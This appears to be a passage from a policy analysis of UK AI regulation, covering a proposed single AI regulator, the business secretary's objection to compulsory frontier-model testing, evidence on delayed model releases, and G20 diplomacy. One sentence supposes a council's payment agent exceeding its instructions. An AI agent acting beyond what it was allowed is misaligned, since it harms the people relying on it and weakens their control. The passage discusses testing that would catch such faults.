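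But the regulator could do this only if Parliament also created duties for it to enforce, and those duties would have to cover bad advice to adults. The regulator would take years to set up and would probably recruit many of its experts from Ofcom, the ICO and the AI Security Institute. Companies might also have to answer to two regulators about the same product.

Chakrabarti's comparison suggests a way to limit that problem. The medicines regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, but other bodies inspect hospitals and discipline doctors. An AI regulator could similarly approve high-risk products and supervise their developers, while the ICO, Ofcom and the equality commission oversaw how organisations used the products. The new body would then do work that nobody does now, and the existing regulators would still use their expertise.

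The equality commission would need more money under any of these plans. A new regulator that found evidence of discrimination would probably want to pass the case to the commission, which would still be short of investigators. Ministers could increase its funding while Parliament is still debating whether to create a single regulator.

### What ministers have said

In February, Chakrabarti told Narayan that none of the three regulators could stop a new AI product. He replied that the government had focused on "regulatory regimes that operate robustly in being able to tackle harms". This was the closest he came to saying whether he wanted a single AI regulator, and no member asked him directly.

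Narayan also told Dame Chi Onwurah that he hoped the equality commission was looking at harm from AI as well as from other causes. Stephenson had explained to the same committee three weeks earlier why the commission could not do more. Narayan mentioned a new fund to help regulators learn about AI, but did not give its size or say whether the commission would benefit. He accepted that some routes to redress worked much better than others, and said that bringing them all up to standard was an important task.

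Since then ministers have not said publicly that they want a single AI regulator. In his September letter to Liam Byrne, Narayan wrote that the government was examining "how our existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond". This suggests that the government would rather adapt existing bodies, but it does not rule out a new one. Officials are reportedly more doubtful because they fear losing early access to American models.

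Ministers plan to create a watchdog for police facial recognition, so they do not oppose all new regulators. But the watchdog would be another specialist body, while the committee wants one regulator for AI in general. Someone the police stopped because the technology misidentified them might then have to choose whether to complain to the new watchdog, the ICO or the equality commission.

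## Whether Britain can legislate alone on the most powerful models

Most companies that build frontier models are in the United States or China. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, thinks this is a reason for Britain not to legislate alone on those models. In his BBC interview on 6 December, he rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

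### What Reynolds argued

*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary's main worry was that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also described the race to build them as largely a contest between two great powers, and said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

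These two points are in tension. If a British law had no influence over foreign developers, it would give them no reason to keep their models out of Britain. Both points can be true only if the law is too weak to change how a company in California trains its models but burdensome enough to make the company skip the British market. That is possible, because Britain is a fairly small part of the world market, but it depends a lot on how burdensome the law would be.

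Reynolds wanted Britain to regulate the risks of AI without slowing the country's access to foreign technology, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026).

He did not address most of what the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for on discrimination, privacy and redress. There is some overlap, because the due diligence duties the committee proposed would cover the whole supply chain, including an American developer whose model is used in British hiring software.

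Reynolds is right about frontier models only if a law would make companies withhold them from Britain, or cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access. That loss would also have to be worse than the harm the law prevented.

### Whether companies would withhold their models

The most thorough evidence comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its paper *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared each with the American release.

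| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that companies delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| The same figure for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, once | None |

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Reynolds is therefore right that companies hold products back because of the law. Smith cites the same study as evidence that regulation already delays British access to frontier models.

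Britain never had to wait, however, for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking based on many tests of ability. The EU waited for a leading model once, when the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was delayed, but European programmers could use the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. Delays also became rarer, and neither market had to wait for a publicly released model in the first five months of 2026.

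Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Britain has had that law for years and ministers have no plans to abolish it, so they already accept some risk of delay in return for protecting people's rights.

Fortune (2025) published a complaint in January 2025 that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was not available in the EU or the UK, although Britain had no AI law at the time. Sora arrived in both at the end of February, less than three months after its American launch.

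Uncertainty seems to deter companies at least as much as strictness does. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because regulators there were unpredictable, but would release them in Britain, where data protection law was almost the same. GovAI also thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. A British testing law might therefore do little damage if it set a clear timetable, but a lot if it left companies unsure how it would apply.

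The study cannot show what an AI law would do. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data ended.

If American companies stayed away, Britain would still have access to some models, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July and released for download eleven days later. Such models would limit the damage, although they are usually some months behind the best American ones. They would also be much harder to bring under a British testing law,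 because a developer that sells nothing in Britain has little to lose by ignoring it.

### American state laws and federal controls

California and New York have both legislated on frontier models without waiting for the rest of the world. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, and the United States still has no federal AI law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

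No major developer appears to have stopped offering its models in California because of the law. California's economy is larger than Britain's, but New York's is smaller, so New York may be a fairer test of whether a smaller market can set its own rules.

Neither state is a very good guide to Britain, because a company that left either one would be leaving part of its home market. Many of the developers have their headquarters and staff in California. The two laws also require companies to describe their own safety work, but do not require them to give government testers a model before release. The laws are good evidence that Britain could safely require published frameworks and incident reports, since companies have already done most of that work, but they are much weaker evidence about compulsory testing.

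The companies have also kept complying while the federal government has opposed such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the government has resisted state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it is worried about slowing development.

Federal officials have since imposed their own restrictions on access to some models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which returned on 1 July. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

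This partly weakens Reynolds's argument, because Britain lost access for nearly three weeks and no new British law caused it. If Washington can cut Britain off for its own reasons, avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. But the episode also shows that the American government has a quick way to punish a country whose rules it dislikes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, raised the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign rules on American models as overreach.

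The more serious threat may therefore come from the American government rather than the companies. Reynolds spoke only of losing access and did not say who would take it away. The two threats call for different responses. A company might accept a British law that was predictable and cheap to comply with, but an administration that opposed such a law on principle might still object.

### The AI Security Institute's early access

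The early access that developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute is valuable because it helps the government learn what AI tools can do before criminals find out. Constantin reports that the institute found two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

At present, a company's engineers can show the institute an unfinished model and discuss its faults fairly freely. Officials fear, with some reason, that a new regulator would put this access at risk. If the regulator could use a test result to block a product, the company's lawyers might tell its engineers to share as little as possible.

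A legal duty would also cover less than voluntary cooperation does. Parliament could require testing of any model a company wanted to sell in Britain, but a company might use its most capable model only in its own offices in San Francisco. The institute could learn about such a model only if the company chose to show it, so a company that resented the law could comply fully and still tell the institute less than before. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use among the ten gaps it identifies.

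However, ministers' autumn negotiations with developers and the US government showed that the present arrangement is not secure. Narayan also wrote in October that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models, but under a voluntary scheme the companies decide whether anyone else may assess those risks.

Voluntary cooperation also lets the company decide what the public is told. At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

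Parliament could reduce the danger by giving the two jobs to separate bodies. The institute could continue its confidential research with developers, while a regulator checked that each company had submitted its model and dealt with any serious problem. Engineers could then speak to the institute without feeling that they were giving evidence against themselves, though this would not satisfy a developer that objected to any legal duty.

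### What compulsory testing could involve

"Compulsory testing" could mean several different things, and the risk of losing models is not the same for all of them.

| What a law could require | Nearest existing example | What it would change for a developer that already cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | California's SB 53 | Very little |
| Let officials examine a model already on sale | The EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can demand access | Some extra work, and the risk of a fine |
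| Submit each major model before selling it in Britain | The institute's voluntary tests | Little at first, but it could no longer refuse |
| Wait for official permission to sell | China's approval process for public AI services | Possibly a long delay |

Reynolds's fear is most convincing for the last of these, because a company might well launch in America first and leave Britain until later if it had to wait for official approval. He has less reason to fear a duty to submit models, because companies that already give theirs to the institute would have to change little. The duty would mainly affect companies that refuse, whose models most need independent testing.

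The committee has asked for prior approval of systems with a high risk of harming human rights. That could include frontier models, depending on how Parliament defined the top tier, so the committee's plan could fall into either of the bottom two rows.

### Whether the cost would exceed the benefit

A British law could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model elsewhere, and a compulsory wait for testing before release in Britain could make the country less safe. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and its developer releases it in America while British officials are still testing it. A criminal abroad could use the model to attack a British hospital, but the hospital's security staff could not use it to find the flaw first.

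This danger has become more serious. According to Byrne's transcript, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. Defenders who got such tools late would have less time to fix such flaws.

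A testing law could, however, solve this problem fairly simply by letting hospitals, banks and government security teams use a model at once and applying the wait only to general sale. Several companies already run trusted-access programmes, which give selected organisations a model that the public cannot use.

Testing is more useful against harm that begins with a British user. If a council gives an AI agent control of its payments and the agent exceeds its instructions, the harm happens because the council was able to buy the agent. A test before British release could have found the fault, whatever the company did in America. Testers could also warn the people who run essential services about a model's new abilities, even if the testers had no power to delay its release.

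The economic cost is probably smaller than talk of being "cut off" suggests. By the business committee's highest estimate, AI could raise Britain's annual output by a further £38 billion each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a 71-day delay, the EU's longest, stopped all of that growth while it lasted, annual output would end up about £7 billion lower than otherwise. But companies would still have the previous generation of models, so a delay to one new model would cost a small fraction of that. A permanent withdrawal by several leading developers would cost far more, but nothing in GovAI's eight years of data resembles one.

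*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that strict and broad British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risk, but that doing nothing would leave Britain with few tools to protect people. It also argues that other countries are more likely to copy the EU's rules than Britain's, because the EU is a larger market. It suggests that Britain align its rules with existing international commitments and European requirements. This would meet part of Reynolds's objection, because companies would not have to follow a separate British standard.

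### The replies to Reynolds

Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, because Britain already sets safety rules for foreign cars, toys and medicines without first persuading the manufacturers' governments to pass the same rules. But he did not show that AI companies would accept the terms, which is what worries Reynolds.

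Ministers have also been willing to act alone against foreign technology suppliers. In August they asked Parliament for powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove equipment already installed. The proposal adapts the powers Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Britain was prepared to lose Huawei's products because other companies sold similar ones. It has fewer substitutes for the best American models, so ministers have a fair reason to be more careful about regulating them, but they cannot say that a single country is unable to regulate foreign technology.

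At the Doha Forum the day before Reynolds spoke, the chief of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for AI models to be tested before release. She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). Her reason was that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). This is most obviously true of models that anyone can download, which she also wanted tested.

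Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared mandatory testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain spends on the AI Security Institute with the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI, about 25,000 times as much.

Her comparison supports a legal duty more than a voluntary norm, since an aircraft manufacturer cannot choose to skip its safety checks. It also suggests a risk for Britain, because a smaller market with its own approval process can wait longer for new products. After leaving the EU's medicines system, Britain approved most of the new medicines of 2023 later than the EU did, according to the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank.

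The medicines regulator responded by relying more on approvals from trusted foreign regulators, including the American one. Britain could do the same with AI by accepting a test that another competent government had already carried out. A developer would then need one good test instead of a separate one for every country.

Meta and Microsoft had asked the human rights committee for something similar in February. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told members that everything about advanced AI was "transnational by design", and worried that differing national approaches were distracting people from the actual risks. Rob Sherman of Meta said his company does not build separate models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly.

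The companies' evidence gives Reynolds only limited support, because it is a good argument against a British rule that conflicts with other countries' rules but not against one that matches them. In Computer Weekly's account, neither company threatened to withhold models from Britain. Calling for global standards also puts no burden on a company while governments are far from agreeing on any, and Sherman stopped short of calling for binding global treaties.

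### International agreement as the alternative

The government is offering voluntary testing for now while it seeks international rules. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common standards before they introduce a dedicated law at home. Their main opportunity to agree them is Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

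Burnham had been preparing for this since September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker that could secure a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He now wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the summit's host city. He warned that AI could outpace human oversight (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

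One of the four principles he proposed in November was independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the AI companies. That goes further than some of the testing duties Reynolds rejected. The two ministers' positions are consistent if both think independent checks are right but no country should impose them first. A company could avoid a test that only Britain required by staying out of the country, but it could not stay out of every large economy.

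Burnham also said that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. If they meant it, they would be less likely to punish Britain for intervening, though they may have had international rules in mind.

The G20 is a good place to bring the main countries together, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. The American government opposes frontier AI laws in its own states, so it may be reluctant to accept one from abroad. Even a successful summit could produce only a statement that each country would then have to put into law, so Parliament would still have to decide whether to legislate.

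The business committee has asked for evidence on a more ambitious idea, a convention on AI safety and security that countries would agree in 2027. It also wants domestic measures in the short and medium term, rather than waiting for the convention. Metreweli's proposal for crisis hotlines with China is more modest and could probably happen sooner, because governments can set up a hotline without agreeing on what AI companies should do.

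Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish. Parliament could, for example, pass a testing duty now and let ministers bring it into force once the EU or several other large economies had a similar one. This would give Britain a credible offer to make at the G20 and give companies time to prepare. But the public would have to rely on voluntary tests until then, possibly for years.

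### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a repeat of GovAI's study for the period since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. If companies began to launch major models later in the EU than in Britain, and said the AI Act was the reason, Reynolds's prediction would have much stronger support. If the gap stayed as small as it was in early 2026, it would look doubtful for any British law of similar strength. The new study would have to separate the effects of the AI Act from those of data protection law, which caused most of the earlier delays.

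New York will provide a weaker test from January. Developers are unlikely to leave the state, but their compliance costs would show how much a smaller market's rules add to the cost of complying with California's.

Ministers hold much of the evidence about the AI Security Institute and could publish how many major models it tested before release in 2026, how long it had with each one, how often companies refused, and whether any company changed a model because of the results. If refusals are rare and companies act on the institute's findings, a legal duty would add little. If several important models reached the public without a test, Britain is already losing the access that Reynolds wants to protect. Ministers could privately show a parliamentary committee any figures that are too sensitive to publish.

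A parliamentary committee could also describe a specific duty to developers, such as submitting a model 30 days before its British release, and ask each company whether it would still sell in Britain. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate how likely they are to withdraw, but a public refusal would be awkward for one that advertises its commitment to safety. The American government's answer would be the hardest to get, though ministers may already have a good idea of it from their talks in the autumn.
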